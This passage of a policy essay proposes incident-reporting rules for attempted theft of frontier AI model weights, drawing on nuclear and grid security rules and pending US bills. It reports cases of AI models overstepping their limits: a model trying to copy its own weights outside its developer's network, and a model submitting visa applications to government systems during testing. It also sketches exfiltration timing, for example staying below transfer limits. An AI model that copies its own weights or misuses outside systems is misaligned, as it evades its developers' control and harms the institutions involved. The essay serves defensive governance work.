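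The wider duty took effect in January 2021. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards under FERC's supervision, publishes a yearly count of reports. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) lists 16 reports in four years, all about attempts. One of the three reports from 2024 described 20 alerts about failed logins from Wyoming and Florida with the same username. Another company reported two waves of password guessing, about a month apart, that locked staff out of their accounts. A third company reported that a foreign address had scanned its control network before the firewall blocked it. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) says only one report was filed in 2025, the fewest on record.

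A named boundary therefore seems to answer the objection about volume, but power companies now appear to report too little. It is hard to believe that only one attempt reached the perimeter of any company bound by the standard in 2025. A likely reason is that the standard lets each company set its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023) accepts that the wording is too unclear to achieve its purpose. NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team Meeting* (2025) records that the team rewriting the standard heard in May 2025 that companies had not classed some events as compromises because the events did not directly affect the grid.

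At another meeting that month, a participant suggested a definition that would leave less to each company's judgement. According to NERC's notes, an attempt would include any action that "circumvents, disables, or renders ineffective" a required security control, whatever its practical effect. This would work well for AI developers because it would cover an intruder who gets past one login check and fails at the next, but not a program that repeatedly guesses passwords without success.

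The definition is too narrow to use alone because, unlike the nuclear rule, it would leave out someone who reaches the last barrier but doesn't get past it. A developer could report these attempts as well as the events the definition covers without many false alarms, provided that outsiders must first break into the company's network to reach the last barrier.

### Do model weights have a fence?

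Weights have no single fence, but a developer can draw boundaries around them in at least four places, and some work better than others.

The most obvious place to draw the boundary is around storage. The developer can keep the master copies on a few servers and treat any unauthorised attempt to connect to those servers as a boundary event. But a model in use is also loaded onto the many machines that answer customers' questions, often in several data centres. Unlike a reactor's control network, which can be cut off from the internet, these machines must handle requests from the public, so the boundary there has to depend on what someone tries to do. Trying to take control of a machine that runs the model is an attempt on its weights, but asking the model for forbidden advice is not.

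The second boundary is the approval to read or copy the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, requires a second person to authorise access. The theft of an approved engineer's password is worth reporting even if nobody has used it. The NRC treats a forged badge the same way if it could let someone into a protected area.

Limits on outgoing data are a third boundary and may catch a thief who has passed the other two. They will also produce false alarms, because engineers have legitimate reasons to move large files. A thief could stay below the limit, although copying the whole model might then take weeks.

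Staff with access are the hardest case because they don't have to cross any boundary. A rule limited to unauthorised people would not cover an employee like Linwei Ding, whom Google had allowed to open the files he copied, just as the NRC's guide does not cover people who lied to pass a background check. The nuclear term "diversion" is more useful here because it includes insiders. For weights, the boundary for staff would be the list of approved places and purposes, and a copy outside that list would be a boundary event.

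The boundaries also have to cover copies of the weights that a developer gives to someone else. LLaMA and Mistral's older model both leaked through outside recipients. The nuclear rules treat a truck carrying dangerous material as a small site of its own, and the eCFR text requires a report of an attempt to get into one. A developer could likewise require its cloud providers, contractors and customers to report attempts to gain unauthorized access to their copies.

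### From millions of contacts to a few reports

The table shows a year of attacks on an imaginary developer. All the numbers are invented and only illustrate how the filter works.

| Stage | Invented number | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile contacts with any company system | 20,000 a day, or 7.3 million a year | Blocks them automatically |
| Attacks aimed at this company or its staff | 3,000 a year | Looks for patterns |
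| Intrusions into ordinary accounts or office systems | 40 a year | Investigates and logs |
| Alerts at a boundary around the weights | 12 a year | Investigates immediately |
| Boundary alerts without an innocent explanation by the deadline | 4 a year | Reports |

This developer reports about one hostile contact in 1.8 million. Ten such developers would send 40 reports a year. Even if the invented number of reports were ten times too low, the agency would receive only about one a day.

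The filter fails if the servers that store the weights are open to the internet, because every automated scan would then reach the boundary. But that exposure would be a more serious problem than the extra reporting, and the large number of boundary alerts would help to reveal it.

Some reports will also become less useful over time. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting an agency adjust what companies must report, since events that are surprising now may later be well understood. The agency could start with a fairly broad reporting requirement and drop the kinds of attempts it learns nothing from, which is easier than finding out about attempts that nobody has to report.

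### Three thresholds and what they miss

The nuclear rules require a report when there is "reason to believe" that a person has attempted theft, even if the attempt had little chance of success. Applied to model weights, this test would miss an intruder whose purpose is unclear. Someone inside a developer's network may want to steal the weights, get into the payroll or send spam, and the developer may never find out which. The NRC's separate entry on attempted access avoids this problem because it requires no judgement about motive.

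The nuclear test also covers threats. If the same wording applied to AI developers, they would have to report an anonymous email claiming to have copied a model. Such emails are easy to send, so a duty to report all of them could again produce too many reports. A developer could reasonably log an unsupported claim and report one that comes with evidence, such as a fragment of the file. The NRC no longer lets sites wait to judge whether a bomb threat is credible, but a bomb may leave only minutes to act.

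The "credible prospect" test in Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would filter out routine probing, but it would also exclude some of the most useful warnings. If a skilled foreign intelligence agency attacked a well-defended developer and failed early, the developer could honestly conclude that the attempt never had a credible prospect of success. The same attacker might then succeed against a competitor with weaker defences that had received no warning. Companies with better security would therefore have less to report about who is attacking them. An estimate of how close an attempt came to succeeding might help the agency receiving reports decide how urgently to respond, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the attempt must be reported.

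A threshold that requires reports only after someone gains access, as in the FRONTIER Act, is the easiest to apply when the developer keeps good records. It would miss a stolen password that nobody has used and an intruder who stops at the last login check. It may also miss an employee who has permission to open the weights and is caught preparing to copy them. If the records are poor, it could miss a successful theft as well, because the developer would have no evidence that anyone had reached the weights. Power companies made no reports in 2015 and 2016 because their threshold was even higher and covered only attacks that affected the running of the grid.

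The best trigger would probably combine the two nuclear tests. A developer would report if it had reason to believe someone had tried to cross a named boundary around the weights without authority, or had tried to steal them by any other route. It would not have to prove the person's motive or estimate the chance of success. None of the US laws or bills described above uses this combination.

### Nothing is missing after a theft

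Counting can reveal missing plutonium but not copied weights, so the only evidence of a theft may be a login, an unusual transfer or a gap in the records. The duty to report must therefore begin with suspicion, and finding no proof of theft should not be enough to end it. That finding is strong evidence against theft if complete records cover every route out of the system, but very weak evidence if the records are missing. A developer that wants to retract a report, or avoid making one, should have to show which records it checked and whether they could have revealed a theft.

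Another difference is that a theft may be discovered late, as in Ding's case. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery still works, but the duty to report must not lapse because the theft is old. The developer may have replaced a model that was copied seven months earlier, but the thief's method may still work. The developer also needs to keep its records long enough to investigate, because deleting them after a month would make most late discoveries impossible.

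The third difference is that an AI model that can run programs and use networks might try to copy its own weights to another computer. This has no nuclear counterpart, and the nuclear tests refer to "a person", so a rule that borrowed their wording could leave out such attempts.

Moran's House bill covers a model attempting to exfiltrate weights or help transfer them "outside of a testing environment", but that phrase is unclear. It could mean that the attempt must take place outside a test, or that the weights must be heading out of one. On the first reading, a developer might not have to report a model that tried to send its real weights to the internet during an evaluation. This would be a serious gap, since the Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation.

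A blanket exemption for tests would therefore be too wide, but some exemption is necessary. Researchers try to get models to copy themselves, and one experiment may involve thousands of trials. Those trials belong in a research paper or a safety report if the weights are dummies and the network is simulated. The developer should report an attempt when the model acts against real controls or tries to move real weights, even during a test. Why the model made the attempt doesn't matter here, because a model that copies its weights after misunderstanding an instruction has still found a way to get them out.

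### What counts as a weakened safeguard?

A broken safeguard is a condition rather than an attempt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) similarly distinguishes hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, from near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The paper covers harm caused by AI and leaves out attacks on AI systems, but the distinction is useful here because a developer always has some hazards. Software needs updates, staff leave without returning their passes, and servers get misconfigured. Reporting every hazard would again produce too many reports.

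The NRC uses an approved plan to decide which failures matter. AI developers have no equivalent, and the obvious substitutes each have problems.

The framework that a large developer must publish under California law is a convenient baseline because it already exists. But a public document can't safely describe every safeguard, and the company decides what to promise and can word it in general terms. If it promises "appropriate access controls", nobody can say whether the failure of one login check breaks that promise.

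RAND's security levels are independent of any one company, which makes the standard harder to lower quietly. But because they describe attackers rather than controls, they can help a company decide how much protection a model needs but don't show whether a particular failure matters. An engineer who finds a login check switched off cannot easily tell whether the company has dropped from level 3 to level 2.

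A confidential list of controls would be closer to the nuclear security plan. For each model, the developer would list the controls it relies on to protect the weights, what each is meant to do, and how quickly the company must replace it if it fails. A government agency or an independent verifier would check the list. The published framework could describe the aims, and a RAND security level could set how strong an attacker the controls must withstand together.

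### How long should a developer have to cover a gap?

The 1987 guide usually gave nuclear sites ten minutes to respond, roughly long enough to send a guard. A developer may be able to act faster by blocking an account or stopping outgoing transfers. How long it can safely take depends on how quickly a thief could copy the weights through the remaining defences.

Taking a few hours to repair a login check may be acceptable if a limit on outgoing data still means that copying a two-terabyte file would take 18 days. But if the limit itself fails on a connection that carries 100 billion bits per second, a thief could copy the file (16 trillion bits) in 160 seconds. No guard or engineer could respond reliably in that time, so any substitute for the limit would have to be automatic.

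These figures are best treated as upper limits. A thief may compress the weights, as someone had with the leaked Mistral model. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two would cut the 160 seconds to 40. A thief may also use several connections at once, or may have started copying before anyone noticed the failure.

That last possibility calls for a stricter rule than the nuclear one. A nuclear licensee can often just log an old gap in its fence if it covers the gap quickly. An AI developer should also have to consider the time before it discovered a gap in the security around its weights. A log entry is enough if the developer can show from reliable records that nobody used the gap. Otherwise, it should report the gap, even if it closed it within a minute of finding out.

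### The temptation to promise less

Any rule that measures failures against a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. If a developer lists only three controls, it doesn't have to report the failure of a fourth. If it allows itself a week to replace a broken alarm, it doesn't have to report a delay of several days.

The NRC's rules have a version of this problem. Because a vehicle barrier counts as "required" only if the security plan relies on it, a site could build an extra barrier, leave it out of the plan and avoid some reporting duties when it breaks. But the NRC approves the plan, and a reactor licensee generally needs the agency's permission before weakening it. A developer that writes its own framework needs no such approval to adopt or weaken it.

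Arnold and Llerena warn of the same incentive in risk assessments. If a company must report only when it carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously.

The simplest remedy is a minimum list of controls that a developer can't leave out. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that faulty test environments caused the recent testing failures at leading AI developers, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If that is right, a regulator could take many of the minimum controls from existing standards, although they may not cover a model that tries to copy itself.

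Rules could also require developers to give notice when they remove a control from the list or allow themselves more time to replace one. Whatever a developer has promised, it should have to report a gap that someone could have used to reach the weights if its records can't rule out a theft. Commercial pressure may help a little, since customers and governments prefer companies that promise strong security, but it would not help much if the list is confidential, because customers would never see it.

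### Eight cases

No law or regulator has classified the following cases, so the answers in the middle column are proposals. "At once" means before the developer has finished investigating, and "later" means after a short inquiry has established the main facts. The last column gives the nearest existing rule or bill, if there is one.

| Case | Proposed answer | Nearest rule or bill |
|---|---|---|
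| Automated programs scan the company's website and guess passwords all night | Ignore, apart from routine security records | The NRC's cyber guide leaves out routine attacks stopped at the boundary |
| An attacker emails an engineer with access to weights, then phones to urge the engineer to open the attachment, without success | Report later | The NRC's cyber rule gives eight hours |
| Someone with a stolen password passes one login check and fails at the last one before the weights | Report at once | The NRC gives four hours for an attempt to enter a protected or vital area |
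| Records show a large, unexplained transfer from a weights server seven months ago | Report at once | The NRC gives one hour for suspected theft of classified information |
| A researcher copies weights to an unapproved laptop to work at home and admits it the next day | Report later | None close enough to settle it |
| A login check was off for three weeks, but complete records show only approved access | Log | The NRC allows a log entry if the site covers a newly found gap in time |
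| The same check was off for three weeks, and the records are incomplete | Report later | None; this is stricter than the usual nuclear rule |
| During ordinary work, a model tries to send its weights to an outside computer and a traffic limit stops it | Report at once | Moran's bill covers the attempt |

The email and phone call would be worth reporting. One call to one engineer is probably minor, but an agency that heard of similar calls at three developers in the same week would see a pattern that none of them could see alone. The developer has time for a short inquiry before reporting because the attacker has not yet reached a boundary.

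The researcher's laptop is the most debatable case. The researcher may be as innocent as the contractor who forgot about a pistol, an incident the NRC lets a licensee log. But guards can end the danger by taking the pistol away, while the weights may already have been copied from the laptop. The developer would also be relying on the word of the researcher, who has the most to lose. Reporting is safer unless the developer can establish that nobody else had access to the laptop and that the researcher made no other copy, which will often be difficult.

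The two cases with the broken login check involve the same failure for the same three weeks and differ only in the quality of the records. This could tempt a company to keep records that look complete but miss the important routes. A verifier would need to test the records in advance, for example by moving a dummy file out of the weights server and checking whether the transfer was recorded.

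## Who should receive reports about model weights, how fast, and with what protection?

A nuclear licensee that finds an intruder can call one agency at any hour. That agency has licensed the site, approved its security plan and can send inspectors to check the report. No US agency has all of these roles for AI developers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a new federal framework as de facto licensing of AI models, but when he wrote in mid-October, the administration had not published the framework and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

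Several agencies could receive reports about model weights, and they differ in what they know and what they can do.

| Receiver | What it could do with a report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Compare reports from several developers | New to this work, with powers that depend on which House bill passes |
| CISA | Warn other companies and advise on removing an intruder | Does not oversee AI developers' security |
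| FBI | Investigate the thief and look for links to foreign governments | Has little reason to pursue a broken safeguard if nobody committed a crime |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Alert other state agencies and publish anonymised summaries | Mainly handles disasters, with no counterintelligence role |
| EU AI Office | Demand documents from the provider and propose fines | Cannot pursue a thief in the United States |

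Who should receive a report depends on the event. The FBI is the obvious choice for a theft in progress, while a login check that was off for three weeks is a matter for an agency that oversees security. The NRC's rule on suspicious activity requires the licensee to call the police, the FBI and the NRC in turn. A developer in the middle of an attack would do better to call one office that alerts the others. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but would not require sharing or set a deadline for it. Commerce could therefore hold a report of a suspected theft without telling the FBI.

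The European Union has already simplified its reporting chain by letting a defined class of providers report directly to the EU AI Office instead of going through member states, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The study, which leaves out the US and China, found only three provisions that state both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report, two of them from the EU.

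McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advises governments to start with AI security incidents. This seems sensible for stolen weights, because governments already have agencies that deal with break-ins and spies, but few officials have investigated a model's behaviour.

### Regulator or neutral desk?

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems run by regulators with those run by agencies that do not regulate. They aim to show when a particular choice is appropriate rather than recommend one design for every purpose. A regulator can act on what it learns, but companies may tell it less for that reason.

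US aviation combines voluntary reporting with compulsory investigation. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. After a crash, a separate board investigates and can subpoena evidence. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a similar mixture for AI, including mandatory reports to an independent external body.

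A neutral desk would suit weaker signals, such as the phone call to an engineer who did not open the attachment, but it is less suitable for a suspected theft of weights. In aviation, a confidential report can hide which of thousands of pilots filed it and still be useful. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and the agency must know which one the intruder is in before it can help.

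### What can a receiver do if it cannot investigate?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. It calls for reporting systems that do all three. Its examples concern AI agents that misbehave, but the same aims apply to reporting stolen weights.

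The Hugging Face breach shows that a system can get an incident reported without ensuring that it is independently investigated. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable under European law, though he warns that future incidents may not be. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. The investigations of this breach were voluntary and limited, and they left important questions unanswered.

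Critics of the FRONTIER Act similarly complain that it would create an office to collect reports without the power to investigate them. They are mostly right. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House, requires the new Under Secretary of Commerce to review every incident report from a developer, but it does not let the Under Secretary subpoena records or question staff under oath. The Under Secretary could require more detail in each report by regulation, but only on questions the office had thought of in advance.

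The bill does contain a partial substitute. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order a "very large" developer to obtain an extra assessment from a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records, inspect systems and speak to staff, and the Under Secretary could then ask for the full report and the material behind it. This comes fairly close to an investigation, with two limits:

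- A developer is "very large" only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A smaller company that had trained a frontier model would owe the same 72-hour incident report, but the office would have no comparable way to check it.
- The verifier might be the one that the developer already employs. It would then be examining the failure of security that it had recently assessed, and might have approved.

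The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a developer's use of a model if that use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would be strong against a model that is attacking other companies' computers, but it would do little about a theft, because switching off the developer's copy does not affect the thief's. At most, the Secretary could keep the developer from using the model until the developer had repaired its security.

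Moran's bill is much stronger on this point. The Secretary of Commerce could inspect records, subpoena witnesses, question them under oath and conduct investigations in the United States and abroad. But these powers are for enforcing the duty to report. Commerce could use them to find out whether a developer had hidden a theft, and would probably learn a good deal about the company's security in the process. The bill does not clearly let Commerce use them to judge whether that security had been good enough, which NRC inspectors do routinely.

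An agency that can't investigate can still use a report to warn other developers, and a company that has described an incident in writing will find it harder to change its account later. But without inspectors or subpoenas, the agency would have to accept the developer's word on the most important question, whether any weights got out. The NRC accepted Exelon's answer about sleeping guards at Peach Bottom even though it had inspectors at the plant.

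The investigator also needs a secure legal basis. In 2022 the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyberattacks, but the board had no basis in statute and no power to issue subpoenas. It produced a detailed report in 2024 on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025 the government dissolved the board by memo while it was investigating attacks on telephone companies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which is now building a channel for incident reports, also has no basis in statute, so a later administration could drop the channel just as easily.

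### How fast?

An early report would mainly help other developers, which could search their own networks for the same intruder. It would probably not stop the theft it describes, because a thief with a fast enough connection could copy a frontier model in minutes, before the company could report it. But the FBI may be able to trace the copy while it is on a rented server, before the thief moves it out of reach. If a foreign agency has recruited an employee, investigators may want to watch that employee for a few days before the company reveals its suspicion.

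The usual objection to a tight deadline is that it takes people away from containing the attack. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group for leading AI developers, adds in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that deadlines often assume a company has already found the root cause. If it hasn't, either the report will be unreliable or writing it will be an unreasonable burden.

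This is a good argument against asking for a full account quickly, but a weaker one against a short first notice. That notice could be almost as brief as the NRC's 15-minute call. The developer would report which model the attacker was after, whether the attack is still going on, whether weights may have left the company's network, and whom to call back. A lawyer or manager who is not fighting the intruder could give the notice. It should go by phone or another channel outside the company's network, because an intruder who can read the company's email would see an emailed report and learn that the company had noticed the attack.

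Both House bills allow some staged reporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could amend its report after the first 72 hours. Under Moran's bill, the first report would need to include only what the developer knew at the time, and the developer would supplement it as it learned more. The Secretary could set a deadline shorter than seven days, and would have to require faster reports of any imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The European code works in much the same way, with regular updates and a final report.

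*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines that depend on severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the most benign. If severity meant harm done so far, a developer would have 15 days to report stolen weights, because nobody has been hurt on the day of the theft. The NRC's deadlines depend partly on harm, but the shortest one is for cases where others can still protect themselves if they hear in time. By that standard, a developer should have only hours to report a suspected theft of weights.

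The deadline should also match the receiver's hours. Requiring a developer to call within an hour achieves little if the office is closed until Monday. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a desk day and night takes at least five full-time staff. If ten developers sent a total of 40 reports a year, as in the invented example above, a dedicated desk would receive less than one call a week. It would make more sense for developers to send the first notice to an agency that already has staff on duty at night, and for a specialist office to handle the later account.

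Minor events don't need a call and could instead be recorded in a log, as nuclear licensees do, provided that someone outside the company reads it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier that assesses a very large developer at least every six months could read the log, since it would have access to the company's records. Smaller developers would have only an annual audit, or no outside reader if they fall below about $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

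### Why a developer might stay silent

A company that reports an attempted theft gives its customers, investors and the government a reason to doubt its security. Anthropic's experience in October 2026 will not have reassured other developers. The company found in late September that one of its models had submitted visa applications to the State Department during testing, and it told the department on 8 October. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the task force's response the next day in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called the use of government systems "fraudulent", told Anthropic to compensate for any harm, and said that reporting was "not optional", but it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report.

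The task force had some reason to complain, since the incidents had happened in May and August. But another developer could see that disclosure led to a public rebuke, while the penalty for silence was unspecified, and conclude that it was safer not to report.

Moran's bill is meant to change that calculation. Reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws at every level of government, and a developer would not lose trade secret protection or legal privilege by sending one. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, in a civil or criminal case or before a regulator. The same would apply to drafts and messages that the developer wrote solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

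The protection has exceptions that would let the government use a report to deal with a risk to national security or public safety, and to punish a developer for breaking the reporting law itself. The protection also covers only the developer, so prosecutors could presumably still use a report against the thief. The developer would remain liable for the underlying conduct if someone could prove it from information "obtained independently of the report".

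This last exception addresses the objection that the bill would shield negligence. Suppose a developer leaves a login check off for three weeks, a criminal copies the weights, and someone later uses the copy to attack a hospital. The hospital could not use the developer's report in court, but it could still demand the login records and question the engineers, because that evidence exists independently of the report.

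The exception is fair in principle and preserves the right to sue, but it may be hard to use. In many cases, nobody outside the company would know enough to bring a case. The hospital would first have to learn that the attacker used a stolen model and whose model it was. The report might be the only document linking the attack to the company's model, and it would be secret. If someone who had read the report tipped off a state attorney general, the attorney general could also expect a long argument about whether the later evidence was independent of the report.

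The bar on using reports "to regulate" a developer is harder to defend. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that reports could help policymakers design better targeted rules. If several reports from one company showed that it had no working limit on outgoing data, the obvious response would be to make it install one. Commerce might be able to require this under the exception for national security risks, but the company could challenge the order in court. The NRC faces no such restriction, and its inspectors can follow up a licensee's report with a violation notice.

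The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem. It would not limit the use of an incident report against the developer that sent it, so a cautious company lawyer would advise writing as little as possible. The Under Secretary would have to give access only to officials who need to know, but the bill's express exemption from the federal freedom of information law covers the verifiers' assessments and not incident reports. Other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, would probably protect much of a report. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive the reports, and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

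A narrower shield would probably work better than either version. The law could bar private lawsuits from using the report itself but let them use all the underlying facts. The government could still use the report to order repairs. The law could also withdraw the protection from a developer that reported late or left out what it knew. Under Moran's bill, which has no such condition, Commerce could fine a developer for reporting late, but the report would still be protected. A conditional shield would give the developer's lawyer a reason to advise reporting quickly.

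### Secret reports and public accountability

A report of a weakened safeguard would show an attacker where to look, and an office that collected such reports would hold a list of weak points at every leading AI developer. Foreign intelligence agencies would want that list. Moran's bill would give the Secretary 180 days to set up procedures to protect the list. It would also require the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or ongoing. Congress has good reason to want this, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

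The simplest precaution is to keep dangerous details out of the report. The agency needs to know that a control failed, for how long, and whether the records can rule out a theft. It rarely needs instructions for repeating the attack. When it does, its staff could read them at the developer's office without taking a copy. Other developers need the attacker's methods and network addresses, but not the victim's name.

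The public also has a claim to these reports. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that AI harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from the same factual record. Confidential reports do not create that shared record. The White House task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards the public as well as the affected organisations. That expectation is reasonable for false visa applications, which had already stopped, but it would be dangerous for a flaw that the developer had not yet fixed.

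Annual statistics are the usual compromise, and the FRONTIER Act would require an anonymised summary from January 2028. But there are so few developers that anonymity would give them little protection. If the agency reported that one company had lost a model's weights, reporters would soon call every developer to find out which one it was. The agency might then make the summary too vague to be informative.

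Delaying publication would give more protection than withholding the company's name. The agency could publish an account of each serious incident once the developer had fixed the weakness and other developers had had time to check for it, perhaps after a year. A few details might have to stay secret for longer, but the public would learn which company was involved and how well it and the agency had responded. In the meantime, an inspector general could check the agency's work. The NRC's inspector general did this after Peach Bottom without publishing details that would help someone attack the plant.

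### The case for staying voluntary

Developers already share some of this information without a law. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about serious risks from frontier AI. The first participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
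- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including likely attackers and their methods
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

An attempted theft of weights fits the second category well. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving their monitoring or looking for the same flaw in their own systems. A company can therefore warn its competitors without giving them a commercial advantage, as long as they keep to the agreement.

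The Forum argues that near misses and warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels like this one. Companies speak more freely when they don't expect a penalty, and a broad legal duty might discourage them from sharing anything that could later count as a reportable event. The Forum also points out that requiring reports does not give the government the staff to respond to them. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* includes a similar suggestion that reports be mandatory for events with serious consequences and voluntary for near misses.

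Nuclear experience gives this view some support. The NRC learned about malware in suppliers' updates from voluntary reports, but then received no notifications in ten years under its mandatory cyber rule. A voluntary system can also start immediately. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September, so developers may have no federal reporting law for some time.

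But the Forum's members would have to obey any new law, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements, but gives no examples or numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, said the details of how the agreement is implemented and used are unclear. Outsiders cannot tell whether any member has used the agreement to report an attempt to steal its weights.

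The agreement also asks companies to share the information they find hardest to disclose. A company may readily tell its rivals about a new way to trick chatbots, since they all have that problem, but it will be less willing to tell them that an intruder came within one login check of its best model. When a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023, the company told neither the public nor the FBI. The warnings would also not reach developers outside the Forum, who may have weaker security.

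*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) takes the opposite position from the Forum. It groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some biological research as "security-critical" sectors, and calls for a legally mandated system for handling incidents after a model is deployed. Starting at deployment would be too late for stolen weights, because a thief might well prefer an unreleased model.

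The two approaches can work together if the law keeps them separate. The duty to report could cover attempts to get past a boundary around the weights, and weakened safeguards where the records can't rule out a theft. Suspicious emails, new attack methods and failures far from the weights could stay in the voluntary channel. Sharing a warning with the Forum should not by itself create a duty to report to the government, because companies would then share less, but it should not replace that duty either. A developer that hears of an attack through the Forum and then finds the same intruder at its own final login check should have to call the government, even if every other member already knows.
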